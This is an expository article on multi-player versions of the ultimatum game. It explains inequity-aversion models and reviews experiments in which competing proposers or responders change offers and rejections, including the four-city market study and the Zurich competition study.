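# The ultimatum game with many players: how groups, competition and networks change offers and rejections

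## The two-player ultimatum game and the ways of adding players

The ultimatum game is a bargaining game that economists and psychologists use to study how people divide money and what they will give up to avoid a bad deal. An experimenter gives one player, the proposer, a sum of money, and the proposer offers a share of it to a second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if not, both get nothing. The game ends after that one exchange, and the players usually never learn each other's names. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published the first experiment in 1982. Their proposers had between 4 and 10 German marks to divide and offered 36.7% on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4.

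Many situations the game models involve more than two parties. Several sellers may bid for one buyer, or a committee may vote on a settlement that also affects people outside the room. Researchers have therefore built versions with three players, ten players, and whole simulated populations. In some of them, offers and rejections differ greatly from those in the two-player game.

### What money-minded players would do

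Suppose that both players care only about their own money and know this about each other. A responder who is offered 5% accepts, because rejecting would leave her with nothing, and she would accept any other offer above zero for the same reason. The proposer can predict this, so he has no reason to offer 5% when 1% would be accepted, or 1% when 0.5% would be.

*A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) sets out the remaining steps. No positive offer can be the equilibrium offer, because a smaller positive offer would also be accepted and leave the proposer with more. An offer of zero leaves the responder indifferent, but if she refused it even some of the time, the proposer would do better to raise it slightly to make sure she accepts. The only equilibrium is therefore for the proposer to offer nothing and the responder to accept. If money comes in coins,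 there is one more equilibrium, in which the responder refuses zero and the proposer offers the smallest coin.

Game theorists call such an outcome subgame-perfect, meaning that nobody could gain by deviating at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Without the condition on unreached points, the game has far more equilibria. If the responder's strategy is to refuse everything under 40%, the proposer's best reply is to offer 40%, and neither can then gain by changing strategy alone. The same reasoning works for any other figure, so there is a continuum of these equilibria, as *Fairness in Multi-Proposer-Multi-Responder Ultimatum Game* (Krakovská, Hanel and Broom, 2024) points out. All but one of them rest on a threat that a responder who cares only about money would not carry out, because refusing an offer of 39%, for example, would cost her that 39% and gain her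 nothing.

### What people do

Experimenters record refusals in two ways. In the direct-response version, the responder sees the actual offer and answers yes or no. This is natural but not very informative, since a responder who accepts 45% might also have accepted 10%. In the strategy method, the responder commits before she learns the offer, either by answering for each possible offer or by naming a single cutoff. The lowest offer she would accept is called her minimum acceptable offer.

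*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that under the strategy method proposers offered more and responders were less willing to accept. One suggestion is that having to think through every possible offer makes people give more weight to fairness. A minimum acceptable offer from one experiment is therefore not fully comparable with a rejection rate from another.

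The mean offer across all 75 results was 40.4%, and the mean rejection rate across the 66 that reported one was 16.2%. Oosterbeek and colleagues left out experiments in which groups made the decisions, as well as a three-person version with two responders, so these averages describe the plain two-player game. Mean offers varied widely between experiments, with 26% in one in the Peruvian Amazon and 51% in one in Japan. Going from the smallest stakes in the data (0.0035% of a country's yearly income per head) to the largest (17.6%) lowered the mean offer by less than six percentage points, though larger stakes made refusals rarer. Fehr and Schmidt tabulated individual offers from several of the same experiments. Of 875 offers, 71% lay between 40% and 50% of the sum and only 3.8% lay below 20%.

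The average rejection rate is modest because few of the offers were low. Responders in Western, industrialised societies almost always accept offers of 40% to 50% but reject about half of those under 20%, according to Krakovská and colleagues' survey of earlier experiments.

A proposer who offers 40% might be generous or might fear a refusal. Experimenters separate the two motives with the dictator game, in which one player divides the sum and the other must accept the division. Forsythe, Horowitz, Savin and Sefton compared the two games in 1994 and found significantly larger offers in the ultimatum game, so fear of refusal accounts for part of the 40%. It does not account for all of it, because dictators also give. In a 2011 meta-analysis by Engel, cited in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023), 64% of dictators gave something, and the average gift, counting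 those who gave nothing, was 28.3%. The two averages come from different sets of experiments, so the gap of about twelve points between them is only a rough measure of how much the threat of refusal raises offers.

### Inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt proposed a way to write these motives down. In their model some people are purely selfish and others dislike unequal outcomes, whether they come out behind or ahead. Take n players with money payoffs x₁ to xₙ. The utility of player i is

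Uᵢ = xᵢ − aᵢ · (1/(n−1)) · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − bᵢ · (1/(n−1)) · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over every other player j. (Fehr and Schmidt write alpha and beta for a and b.)

The first term is the player's own money. The second term, for envy, adds up the gaps between player i and each player who earns more, then multiplies the sum by a. The third term does the same for players who earn less, with the weight b, and can be read as guilt. Dividing by n−1 averages each sum over the other players, so that a person's dislike of inequality does not grow just because there are more players. Player i compares herself with each of the others and does not care about gaps among them.

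The parameter b is never larger than a, so falling behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. It also lies between 0 and 1. At b = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At b = 1, she would throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible. The parameter a has no upper limit. A player with a = 4 who is behind will pay a dollar to make the other player lose $1.25.

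The minimum acceptable offer follows in a few lines. Set the sum to 1 and let the offer be s, less than one half. If the responder accepts, she gets s, the proposer gets 1−s, and the gap between them is 1−2s. Her utility is s − a(1−2s). If she refuses, both get zero, there is no gap, and her utility is zero. She accepts when s − a(1−2s) ≥ 0, that is, when

s ≥ a/(1+2a).

A selfish responder, with a = 0, accepts any offer. A responder with a = 1/3 rejects offers below 20%, and one with a = 1 rejects offers below one third. The threshold never exceeds one half, however large a is. Responders always accept offers of half or more, since refusing would mean giving up a large payoff to remove their own advantage.

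Predicting offers from thresholds requires knowing how common each type of responder is. In the model's original calibration, fitted to earlier ultimatum experiments, 30% of people have a = 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. Their thresholds are 0, 25%, 33% and 44%. Suppose a proposer cares only about money and does not know which type he faces. An offer of zero earns him 30% of the sum on average, an offer of 25% earns 45%, an offer of one third earns 60%, and an offer of 44%, which everybody accepts, earns 56%, so he does best by offering a third. The model can therefore predict fairly generous offers even from a selfish proposer. With these numbers, however, 70% of responders would refuse an offer of 20%, which is more than experiments show.

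The model fits dictator games less well. The recipient cannot refuse, so only b matters, and because the formula is linear, a dictator gives exactly half if b is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Many real gifts fall in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged that dictator experiments suggest a non-negligible share of people have a more gradual dislike of being ahead.

Still, it is useful to have refusing and giving depend on different parameters, because people who refuse low offers do not always give fairly. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, had the same people play both games in two large experiments. Some of those who refused low offers also shared fairly as dictators, but others behaved spitefully, refusing low offers without being fair themselves. A refusal alone is therefore poor evidence that a person cares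 about fairness. In the formula, these spiteful players have a high a and a b that is near zero or negative. The model assumes that b is never negative, although its inventors believed that people with a negative b exist.

### Adding players

In the two-player game, a refusal wipes out both the proposer's share and the responder's, which closes the gap between them. An envious responder gives up her share to close that gap, but with more players she may give it up without closing the gap.

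A responder is decisive if her refusal stops the proposed division. A sole responder is always decisive. When two responders face the same offer s, and a random draw settles who gets it if both accept, a responder is not decisive if the other is going to accept. If she refuses in that case, she gets nothing, her rival gets s and the proposer keeps 1−s. The gaps between her payoff and theirs add up to 1, and since n−1 is 2, her utility is −a/2. If she accepts, half the time she loses the draw and her utility is again −a/2. The other half of the time she gets s, and her utility is s − (a/2)(1−2s) − (b/2)s. That is better than −a/2 by s(1 + a − b/2), which is positive for any positive offer and any permitted values of a and b. A responder with a = 4 would turn down anything under 44% in the two-player game, but with the same preferences she should accept 1% here, because her refusal no longer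 lowers the proposer's payoff.

This is how Fehr and Schmidt explained why people who look fair-minded in bargaining experiments can look selfish in markets. In their account, competition makes fairness irrelevant only when none of the competitors can punish the player on the other side by destroying some of the money. They illustrated this with a hypothetical game in which several proposers bid for one responder, who may take any of the bids. The chosen proposer can then withdraw, in which case everyone gets zero. Selfish players would bid just as they would in a game with the same number of proposers and no withdrawal. But an envious proposer who has offered nearly everything might well withdraw, so the responder may prefer a safe offer of half to a higher one, and proposers have less reason to outbid each other.

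Researchers have added players to the ultimatum game in six main ways, and each does something different to the power to refuse.

Players can also be added as competitors on one side of the game. When several proposers compete for one responder, she can still leave them all with nothing by refusing every offer, but she can also turn one down at no cost if another is as good. When several responders compete for one offer, a responder's refusal blocks the deal only if all the others refuse too. Offers therefore rise when proposers compete and fall when responders do. In *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*, Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008) found that adding just one competitor changed offers substantially.

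The extra person may instead be passive, receiving a share but making no decision. The responder can still veto the whole split, but doing so now costs the passive player money too. If the proposer has treated the passive player badly, accepting means going along with that. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, the responder cares about the passive player only as one more person who may have more or less money than she does, and other theories differ on whether that is right.

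Responders can also vote on a single offer to all N of them, which goes through if at least M accept. A responder is decisive exactly when M−1 of the others accept, so how often she is decisive depends on M. With five responders who each accept with probability 0.8, independently of the others, each is decisive 41% of the time if all five must accept, 15% of the time if three acceptances are enough, and about one time in 600 if one is enough. A responder who dislikes the offer therefore has less reason to think her vote will matter under the last two rules, though a unanimity rule gives every responder a veto.

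A team can play a single role, as proposer or as responder. For the other side, the game is the same as with two players, since a responding team can refuse an offer and its refusal is final. Within a team, each member has only a vote or a voice in the discussion, and the members of a responding team have to agree on the minimum offer they will accept.

When several proposers face several responders, the game becomes a small market. In the version that Krakovská and colleagues analyse, each proposer has a separate sum to divide and announces an offer, and each responder then picks one proposer or none. If several responders pick the same proposer, a random draw decides which of them gets the offered share. A proposer whom nobody picks earns nothing. Rejecting an offer here mostly means choosing another proposer, and it hurts the rejected proposer only if no other responder picks them. Accepting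 is riskier than in the two-player game, because the best offer may attract several responders.

Finally, players can be arranged in a network, where each plays two-player games with a few neighbours. Each responder still decides alone whether an offer is accepted. The network determines whom players meet and whose behaviour they can observe or copy, and a refusal can affect later offers by changing what the neighbours do next.

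### The size of the game and the size of the society

The number of players in a game is separate from the size of the society they live in. Two strangers from a town of 5,000 still play a game with n = 2, and the responder's decision determines the outcome just as it would in a camp of forty. If the size of the town makes a difference, it does so through the expectations and habits the players bring.

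The main evidence on this comes from *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich and colleagues, 2010). The team ran anonymous games with 2,148 people in 15 populations, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to wage workers in Accra and Missouri, for stakes of one day's local wage. Participants played the dictator game, the ultimatum game and a third-party punishment game, in which an onlooker holding half the stake could pay a fifth of that money to make an ungenerous divider lose three times as much. Responders and onlookers decided in advance about each possible offer, in steps of 10%. Offers rose with market integration, measured as the share of a household's calories that it bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. A community 20 percentage points higher on this measure made offers about 2 to 3.4 points higher. Followers of Islam or Christianity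 made ultimatum offers about 10 points higher, but the religious effect on offers disappeared once the analysis controlled for continent, and only about one participant in ten did not follow a world religion. Refusals rose with community size instead. With everything else at its average, the most common minimum acceptable offer predicted by the regression was zero in a community of 50 and half the sum in a community of 5,000. That result excludes Accra, where the team recruited from small firms and had no comparable measure of community size. Henrich and colleagues interpret the pattern as a change in how people enforce norms, with gossip and reputation being enough where everybody knows everybody, and larger places depending more on people who will pay to punish. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because they are correlations across a small number of populations.

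Critics later argued that apparent cultural differences in such comparisons may be responses to local ecological conditions, and the team replied that the critics had compared variation between groups on unequal terms. Engel's meta-analysis found that dictators in less developed countries give more, which is hard to reconcile with dictator offers that rise with market integration. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of 96 ultimatum and 144 dictator results, examined that conflict and found that the less developed a country was, the weaker the evidence that offers in the two games differed. Its measures of development were national, such as income and access to bank accounts, and very different from a household's purchased calories, so the two sets of findings may not concern quite the same thing. *Fair Topologies* (2017) treats the variation across societies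 as still lacking a systematic explanation and proposes the structure of social networks as one cause.

In *Know your neighbor*, Sircar, Turley and colleagues (2018) ran the ultimatum game with 316 pairs of household heads in 35 villages in Sierra Leone, averaging about 220 inhabitants. Proposers offered more when they knew who the responder was. Responders refused only eight offers, which is consistent with the low rate of punishment that Henrich and colleagues found in small communities. If concern for reputation keeps people fair in a village, an anonymous game removes that incentive, and low offers in it may be poor evidence of how villagers treat one another.

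## Nine proposers facing one responder: the four-country experiment

If players in the two-player game cared only about money, the proposer would leave the responder with nothing or the smallest coin, but real proposers offer far more. In *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991) compared this game with one in which proposers compete, running both in the four cities of the title. Ljubljana was then in Yugoslavia and is now in Slovenia.

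The competitive game is a small market. A seller has one object, which is worth nothing to her and about 10 dollars to each of several buyers, usually nine. The buyers bid at the same time, in steps of 5 cents, and the seller then accepts or refuses the highest bid. If she accepts, the highest bidder pays his bid and keeps the rest of the 10 dollars, and the other buyers earn nothing. If she refuses, nobody earns anything. A random draw breaks ties. In ultimatum game terms, each buyer is a proposer and the seller is the responder, so a bid of $9 is an offer of 90%. Participants played ten rounds.

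The two-player game had parallel instructions and also ran for ten rounds, but with a single buyer. Besides allowing a comparison of bargaining with competition, running both games in every city helped test explanations for differences between cities. If people in Tokyo and Pittsburgh bargain differently, the cause could be the translation of the instructions, the currency or the person running the session. But any of these should affect the market too, so these explanations become less plausible if the cities differ in bargaining but not in the market.

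### Why bids climb to the top

If everybody cares only about money, the seller will accept any positive bid, as a lone responder would. If all nine buyers bid $5, each has a one-in-nine chance of winning $5, which is worth about 56 cents on average. A buyer who bids $5.05 instead wins for certain and keeps $4.95.

The same calculation works at any common bid. If the winner would keep g dollars at that bid, matching the others is worth g/9 and bidding one 5-cent step more is worth g − 0.05. Raising the bid is better whenever g is above 5.625 cents, which with 5-cent steps means 10 cents or more.

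| Bid made by all nine buyers | Average earnings from matching it | Earnings from bidding 5 cents more |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 55.6 cents | $4.95 |
| $9.00 | 11.1 cents | 95 cents |
| $9.90 | 1.1 cents | 5 cents |
| $9.95 | 0.6 cents | nothing |

Unequal bids cannot last either. A buyer below the highest bid earns nothing, so he does better by matching or beating it whenever it leaves the winner some money. Only two kinds of equilibrium remain. In one, all nine buyers bid $9.95 and each has a one-in-nine chance of earning a nickel. In the other, at least two buyers bid the full $10 and nobody can earn anything by changing his bid. A single buyer at $10 would not be an equilibrium, because he would gain by lowering his bid. The seller gets at least 99.5% of the money in either case.

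The prediction for the two-player game is just as lopsided in the other direction, with the lone proposer taking almost everything. The number of competing buyers barely changes the prediction for the market. With two buyers instead of nine, a common bid of $9.90 could also be an equilibrium, because a buyer who raised it to $9.95 would earn 5 cents for certain instead of having an even chance of 10 cents.

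### Results in the four cities

Bids in the markets reached the predicted equilibrium after about five or six rounds in each of the four countries, according to Fehr and Schmidt. No seller refused the highest bid, and Roth and colleagues found no differences between countries that affected what people earned.

The two-player games did not reach equilibrium in any of the four countries. By the tenth and last round, proposers had had nine rounds to learn whether responders would accept less. Fehr and Schmidt tabulated the 116 offers made in that round, and 70% were between 40% and 50% of the sum. Only 3% were below 20%, where all of them would have been if players were purely self-interested. Responders also kept rejecting offers, and Roth and colleagues called the frequency of disagreement substantial.

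In bargaining, offers were somewhat lower in Israel and Japan than in the United States and Slovenia, and refusals were significantly rarer. Responders in Jerusalem and Tokyo must therefore have been willing to accept less, because if only the proposers had differed, the lower offers would have met more refusals. Proposers in those two cities may have known this.

Roth and colleagues tentatively attributed these differences to culture, arguing that the identical market results made language, currency and experimenter unlikely causes. The argument is good against some alternatives, such as a confusing translation, which would probably have disturbed the bidding too. It is weaker against anything that affects people's attitudes. An experimenter whose manner made participants slightly more generous or quicker to take offence could change offers and refusals in the two-player game without moving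 the market price, because that price is insensitive to how much people care about fairness. The experiment also used only one city in each country.

### Bidders who dislike inequality

The buyers' own bids give the seller a share as lopsided as any a proposer could try to keep in the two-player game. Fehr and Schmidt showed that this can happen without any selfish buyers. In their model, even buyers who strongly dislike inequality bid to the top instead of stopping at $5.

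With the sum set to 1 and ten players, each payoff gap in their utility function has a weight of one ninth. If the seller accepts a bid of s, a losing buyer gets nothing, so he is behind the seller by s and behind the winner by 1−s. These gaps always add up to 1, so his utility is −a/9 at every price. He therefore suffers as much from inequality when the object sells for $5 as when it sells for $9.95.

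Suppose instead that he wins, at a price of at least half. He keeps 1−s. He is behind the seller by 2s−1, and he is ahead of eight losing buyers by 1−s each. His utility is

(1−s) − (a/9)(2s−1) − (8b/9)(1−s).

Subtracting the −a/9 he would get by losing gives his gain from winning:

(1−s) · (1 + 2a/9 − 8b/9).

For a selfish buyer, the second bracket equals 1 and the gain is just the money. Dislike of being ahead (b) makes the bracket smaller, since winning puts the buyer ahead of eight people. But b is below 1 and never larger than a, so the bracket is always more than one third, and winning is always better than losing. Envy (a) makes the bracket larger. A buyer with a = 4 and b = 0.6, who would refuse anything under 44% as a responder in the two-player game, has a bracket of about 1.36, so he gains more from outbidding the others than a selfish buyer does.

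The bracket also does not depend on the price, so when a buyer compares matching a common bid with raising it by 5 cents, the same factor multiplies both options and cancels out. Like a selfish buyer, he raises his bid whenever the winner would keep 10 cents or more at the common bid. The equilibrium bids are again $9.95 and $10.

It also cannot be an equilibrium for all the buyers to bid below half and the seller to reject every bid. Any buyer could then do better by offering half, because responders in this model accept half or more even if they dislike being ahead.

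Fehr and Schmidt proved the result for bids that can take any value and for proposers who randomize their bids. It also holds when proposers know nothing about one another's preferences. This explains why market outcomes could be similar in four countries while bargaining outcomes differed. The two-player results suggest that the distributions of a and b vary from place to place, but these distributions don't affect the market outcome. Fehr and Schmidt also proposed a harder test, in which two proposers who had been very averse to inequality in other games would bid against each other. The model predicts that the responder would still get everything.

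The algebra depends on how buyers compare themselves with others. In the formula, a loser minds the winner's lead as much as the seller's, dollar for dollar, so a lower price does not reduce his envy. If he compared himself only with the seller, a lower price would reduce it, but he still couldn't lower the price by holding back as long as another buyer was prepared to bid more.

### Whether people in markets care about fairness

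Selfish buyers and strongly inequity-averse ones would have made the same bids, so the bidding does not show that people drop their concern for fairness once they enter a market. Schmidt (2009), in *Social Preferences and Competition*, similarly describes a fair-minded competitor who hurts only himself by insisting on a fair share, since the others will trade without him.

A lone responder, by contrast, can hurt the proposer by refusing. *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States* fits a model of social preferences to the two-player data from the four-country experiment. On average, responders in all four countries put a negative weight on the proposer's earnings, so they would pay something to see him earn less. Subjects in the markets came from the same four cities, but their behavior showed no sign of this preference.

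Following the same people out of a market would give better evidence. Herz and Taubinsky did this in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, with 150 participants in Zurich. They randomly assigned responders to fifteen rounds in a market where two proposers competed for each responder or in one where two responders competed for a single offer. Everyone then played fifteen rounds of a two-player ultimatum game in which responders stated the lowest offer they would accept. In the first of these rounds, that minimum averaged 49 of the 100 chips among responders whom proposers had competed for, and 36 among those who had competed with another responder. Both groups still cared how proposers treated them, but their market experience had changed what they would accept.

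The market in Zurich was milder than the one Roth and colleagues ran. The two competing proposers offered 78 chips on average, but each chip was worth three times as much to a proposer as to a responder, so the average split was close to even in money. The responders in this market had also received competing offers, not made them. Herz and Taubinsky ran a further experiment in which proposers and responders swapped roles after the market. From this and another variant, they estimated that half to three quarters of the effect came from seeing the market's offers, and the rest from what people had personally earned.

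Another way to test the idea is to keep the competition but let the competitors retaliate. Fehr and Schmidt discuss a 1997 experiment by Fehr, Gächter and Kirchsteiger in a simulated labour market. A firm offered a wage, several workers could accept it, and a random draw picked one of those who did. The chosen worker then decided how much effort to put in, and effort cost the worker money. Without that last step, competition among the workers would have driven the wage towards zero. Fairness mattered again once a single worker could change what the firm earned. Firms offered substantial wages that did not fall over time, and workers who got higher wages worked harder.

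Schmidt argued more formally that social preferences are irrelevant in a competitive market if and only if two conditions hold. What other people have must not change how a person trades one good off against another, and contracts must specify everything that matters, so that nobody can respond to a bad price with bad work. The sale of an object at an agreed price easily meets both conditions. In the published version, Schmidt (2011) wrote more cautiously that social preferences "tend to be irrelevant" under these conditions.

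Learning offers a rival explanation that does not rely on fairness. Prasnikar and Roth (1992), in *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy*, had already pointed out that the competing explanations of bargaining behaviour imply very different play in three related games, so experiments with all three could distinguish between them. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in extensive-form games*, studied the ultimatum game, the market game and a game about providing a public good. All three have similarly extreme equilibria, but experienced players approach them only in the market and public-good games. Roth and Erev found that simple models, in which people repeat whatever has earned them money before, track behaviour in all three. In the market game, low bids earn nothing and bidders soon abandon them. In the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses 5% loses very little and is slow to learn to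 accept, while a proposer whose 5% offer is refused loses nearly the whole sum and quickly learns to offer more.

Learning explains why bids took five or six rounds to reach the top, which Fehr and Schmidt admit their model cannot do. Fairness may still have slowed the climb. They note that when play in competitive games starts away from the equilibrium, it usually errs towards more equal outcomes. But beginners who do not yet see how strong the incentive to overbid is could produce the same pattern, and we cannot distinguish the two explanations from the bids alone.

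The market can show only so much about the seller's motives because she could consider only the highest bid. She could not choose a buyer who had offered an even split, or take a little less to leave somebody more. This restriction hardly matters in the inequity-aversion formula, because a seller free to choose among all the bids would still take the highest one unless her b was above 0.9. But a seller who wanted to reward a buyer for modest or decent bidding, a motive the formula leaves out, might have chosen differently. No seller refused the highest bid, but this is weak evidence about motives, because once bids had reached $9.95, refusing would have cost the seller $9.95 and the winning buyer five cents.

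## Adding one competitor or four: the Zurich experiment

The four-country market had nine bidders and one seller, who could only accept or reject the highest bid. Fischbacher and colleagues studied much weaker competition. In January 1999 and January 2000 they ran ten sessions in Zurich with 238 students, each of whom played one of four versions of the ultimatum game. One was the ordinary game with one proposer and one responder. Two others had one proposer and either two or five responders, and the last had two proposers and one responder. The sum was always 100 points, so an offer in points is also a percentage.

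With several responders, the proposer makes one offer and they all answer at the same time. If only one accepts, that responder gets the offered share. If several accept, a random draw picks one of them to get it and the rest get nothing. The proposer loses his share only if all of them refuse. With two proposers, both make offers at the same time, and the responder can accept either one or refuse both. Unlike the seller in the four-country market, she can take the lower offer.

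Each student kept the same role for 20 rounds and met new, anonymous partners in every round. The computer drew these partners from smaller groups, which the students did not know about. This gave the experimenters six independent groups for the two-player game and four for each of the other versions, and they compared average offers using these 18 group results. They also set the value of a point so that the 100 points were worth 1.20 Swiss francs per player in every version. The total was 2.40 francs in the two-player game, 3.60 with three players and 7.20 with six.

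### How far one competitor moves the offer

If all players care only about money, adding a second responder should change nothing, because a lone responder already accepts one point and the proposer can't gain from competition. Adding a second proposer should greatly increase what the responder gets. As in the nine-bidder market, the proposers should outbid each other until neither can gain by bidding more. With two proposers bidding in whole points, that happens at 98, so the responder should get at least 98.

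Inequity aversion predicts different offers in three of the four games. Fischbacher and colleagues computed these predictions from the original calibration of the Fehr-Schmidt model. The table lists both sets of predictions beside the average accepted offers.

| Version | Selfish players | Inequity-averse players | Accepted offers, all 20 rounds | Accepted offers, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
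| Two proposers, one responder | 98 or more | 98 or more | 70.3 | 77.8 |
| One proposer, one responder | 0 or 1 | 43.4 | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| One proposer, two responders | 0 or 1 | 17 | 25.5 | 18.8 |
| One proposer, five responders | 0 or 1 | 4 | 16.2 | 13.8 |

By the last round, adding one responder to the two-player game had cut the average accepted offer by more than half, and adding three more lowered it by only another five points. Adding one proposer to the two-player game instead nearly doubled it. The averages differed from the first round, kept the same order throughout, and moved further apart, mostly during the first ten rounds. With two proposers, the average accepted offer rose from 58 in round one to 69 in round ten and changed little after that, while in the two-player game it stayed almost the same throughout.

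The evidence for an effect of the first competitor is very strong. All six two-player groups averaged more than every group with two responders and less than every group with two proposers. The difference between two and five responders is less certain. It is statistically significant over all 20 rounds (p = 0.028) but not in the last round alone (p = 0.148), and one of the groups with five responders averaged 23.5, about the same as the groups with two responders.

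Selfish players would not have produced the drop from 41 to 19, although most people would probably attribute it to self-interest. Fischbacher and colleagues call this ironic. The usual model of self-interest is based on the wrong assumption that even a lone responder has no power, so under this model competition among responders has no effect.

### Two reasons why refusing loses its force

A second responder can weaken the threat of refusal even if nobody changes her behaviour. Suppose half of all responders would refuse a certain offer. A proposer facing one responder loses everything with probability 0.5. With two responders, the proposer loses everything only if both refuse, which happens with probability 0.25. With five, the probability is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.03. Fischbacher and colleagues call this the statistical effect. It requires responders to differ, since five identical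 responders would all refuse or all accept.

They call the other reason the belief effect. A responder who expects a rival to accept no longer thinks her own rejection would block the deal, so she may accept an offer she would refuse if she were alone.

In practice, a responder is seldom sure what her rival will do. The earlier calculation for two responders, which assumed that the rival would accept, can be extended to cover this. Let p be the probability that the single rival accepts, and let the offer s be a fraction of the sum, below one half. If the responder refuses, then with probability p the rival takes the offer, and the responder's envy of the other two costs her a/2. Otherwise nobody gets anything and her utility is zero. If she accepts, she loses the draw with probability p/2, at the same cost of a/2. With the remaining probability she gets the offer, and her utility is s − (a/2)(1−2s)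 − (b/2)s. Comparing the two choices shows that she accepts when

s ≥ a(1−p) / [(2−p)(1 + a − b/2)].

At p = 1 the threshold is zero, and it rises as p falls.

With the calibrated types, this formula implies that every responder accepts an offer of 17%, the figure in the table. The 30% of responders who are selfish accept any positive offer, so p is at least 0.3. Another 30%, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, want at least 25% in the two-player game, but at p = 0.3 they accept 15%. This raises p to 0.6 for offers of 15% or more. The next 30%, with a = 1 and b = 0.6, want a third of the sum when they are the only responder, but at p = 0.6 they accept 17%. That raises p to 0.9, and then even the most envious 10%, with a = 4 and b = 0.6, accept as little as 8%. A selfish proposer prefers to offer 17% because he keeps 83 points for certain. If he offered a single point, only the selfish responders would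 accept, and he would earn about 50 on average.

Fischbacher and colleagues calculate the highest offer an equilibrium can support, and they point out that other equilibria exist. If every responder expects her rivals to accept any offer, her best reply is to do the same, and the proposer can offer nothing. The inequity-aversion model therefore predicts that offers will fall, but not by how much.

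Competition also weakens the proposer's own reasons for being generous. In the two-player game, giving away a point narrows the gap between the players by two points, so a proposer with b above 0.5 gives half even without the threat of refusal. With two responders, giving away a point narrows the gap with the responder who receives it by two points but the gap with the other by only one, an average of 1.5. A proposer with b = 0.6 then values the smaller gaps at only 0.9 points for each point he gives, so he gives no more than he needs to. The cutoff for b is (n−1)/n, where n is the number of players, so it rises from one half in the two-player game to two thirds with two responders and five sixths with five. In the calibrated population, 40% of proposers would choose an even split with one responder, and none would with two.

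### Selfish players who make mistakes

Refusals of low offers need not come from any concern for fairness. Some of them might be errors. McKelvey and Palfrey developed a way of modelling this in 1995, called quantal response equilibrium. Players choose better options more often than worse ones, but they do not always choose the best, and everyone takes the errors of the others into account. In the common logistic version, the probability of choosing action i is

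Pr(i) = exp(u(i)/μ) / Σ exp(u(j)/μ),

where u(i) is what action i earns on average, the sum runs over all the available actions and μ measures how noisy people are. As μ approaches zero, players always pick the best option. As it grows very large, they choose at random.

A selfish responder in such a model refuses an offer of zero half the time, because refusing costs her nothing. The larger the offer, the less often she refuses it. This looks much like what people do in the two-player game. With rivals present, however, accepting earns her only a chance of the offer, so a mistaken refusal costs her less. The model therefore predicts that selfish but error-prone responders will refuse more often as rivals are added.

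Fischbacher and colleagues illustrated the prediction with μ = 4 points. At that value, a lone responder refuses an offer of 10 about 8% of the time. With one rival, each responder refuses about 19% of the time, and with four rivals about 32%. Despite these extra errors, the proposer is better off with more responders, because the chance that all of them refuse falls from 8% to about 3% and then to less than half a percent.

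Offers would thus fall as responders are added whether players are noisy and selfish or inequity-averse, so we cannot tell from offers alone which account is right. Inequity aversion implies that an individual responder refuses less often when she has rivals, while noisy selfishness implies that she refuses more often. The accounts also differ on how her incentives change if she expects all her rivals to refuse. An inequity-averse responder then has a reason to refuse too, since her refusal would leave the offer with no taker. A selfish responder has more to lose by refusing, because accepting would win her the offer without a draw.

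### What the responders did

The proposer's risk of total refusal fell sharply as the number of responders rose. For offers below 25, it was between 80% and 100% in the two-player game, between 5% and 50% with two responders, and lower still with five. In a regression that controls for the size of the offer, the risk was 29 percentage points lower with two responders than in the two-player game, and 38 points lower with five.

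These figures combine the statistical effect with any change in how each responder behaves, but individual refusal rates separate the two. In the two-player game, every responder who was offered less than 10 refused. If the students facing competition had behaved the same way, they would all have refused such offers, and the statistical effect could not have helped the proposer. But with two or five responders, individual refusal rates for offers below 10 were between 50% and 78%. For every range of offers below 40, the rate with two responders was at least 20 percentage points lower than in the two-player game. With the offer held constant, a responder was 27 percentage points less likely to refuse when she had one rival, and 53 percentage points less likely when she had four.

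The results contradict the idea that refusals are errors by selfish players. Such errors should have become more common with more rivals, but refusals became rarer. Selfish players who err should also never refuse more than half the time, but between 75% and 100% of the responders in all three games refused offers from 0 to 4.

The difference in stakes does not seem to explain the difference in refusals. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that larger stakes make refusals rarer, and an offer of 10 was worth 24 centimes to a lone responder and 72 centimes to one of five. But one of five responders gets the 72 centimes only if she wins the draw, and if all her rivals accept, her chance of winning is one in five. By refusing, she then gives up about 14 centimes on average, less than the lone responder does.

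Fischbacher and colleagues also asked responders what they expected their rivals to do. With two responders, each said whether she thought the other would accept. With five, each said how many of the others she thought would accept. The paper does not report the average answers, but uses the individual ones to identify responders who believed that all their rivals would refuse, and who therefore thought their own decision would determine the outcome. For a given offer, these responders were 37 percentage points more likely to refuse. Once the regression includes this belief, the number of rivals no longer has a significant effect of its own, and the estimated drop in refusals with five responders shrinks from 53 percentage points to about 9.

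A lone responder has no rivals to hold beliefs about, so the better test leaves out the two-player game. In the games with rivals, responders who expected everyone else to refuse were 41 percentage points more likely to refuse themselves. Having four rivals instead of one changed the probability of refusal by about 1 point.

The researchers conclude that beliefs are the main cause of the change in behaviour. The correlation supports this, but people often assume that others think as they do, so a student annoyed by an offer of 12 might have predicted that her rivals would refuse it because she was about to refuse it herself. Her stated belief would then partly repeat the decision it is supposed to explain. An experiment that told responders what their rivals usually did, and varied this information at random, would separate the two explanations. The comparison between the games is more reliable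 because it does not depend on stated beliefs. Refusals fell when rivals were added, which is what inequity aversion implies and the opposite of what selfish errors imply.

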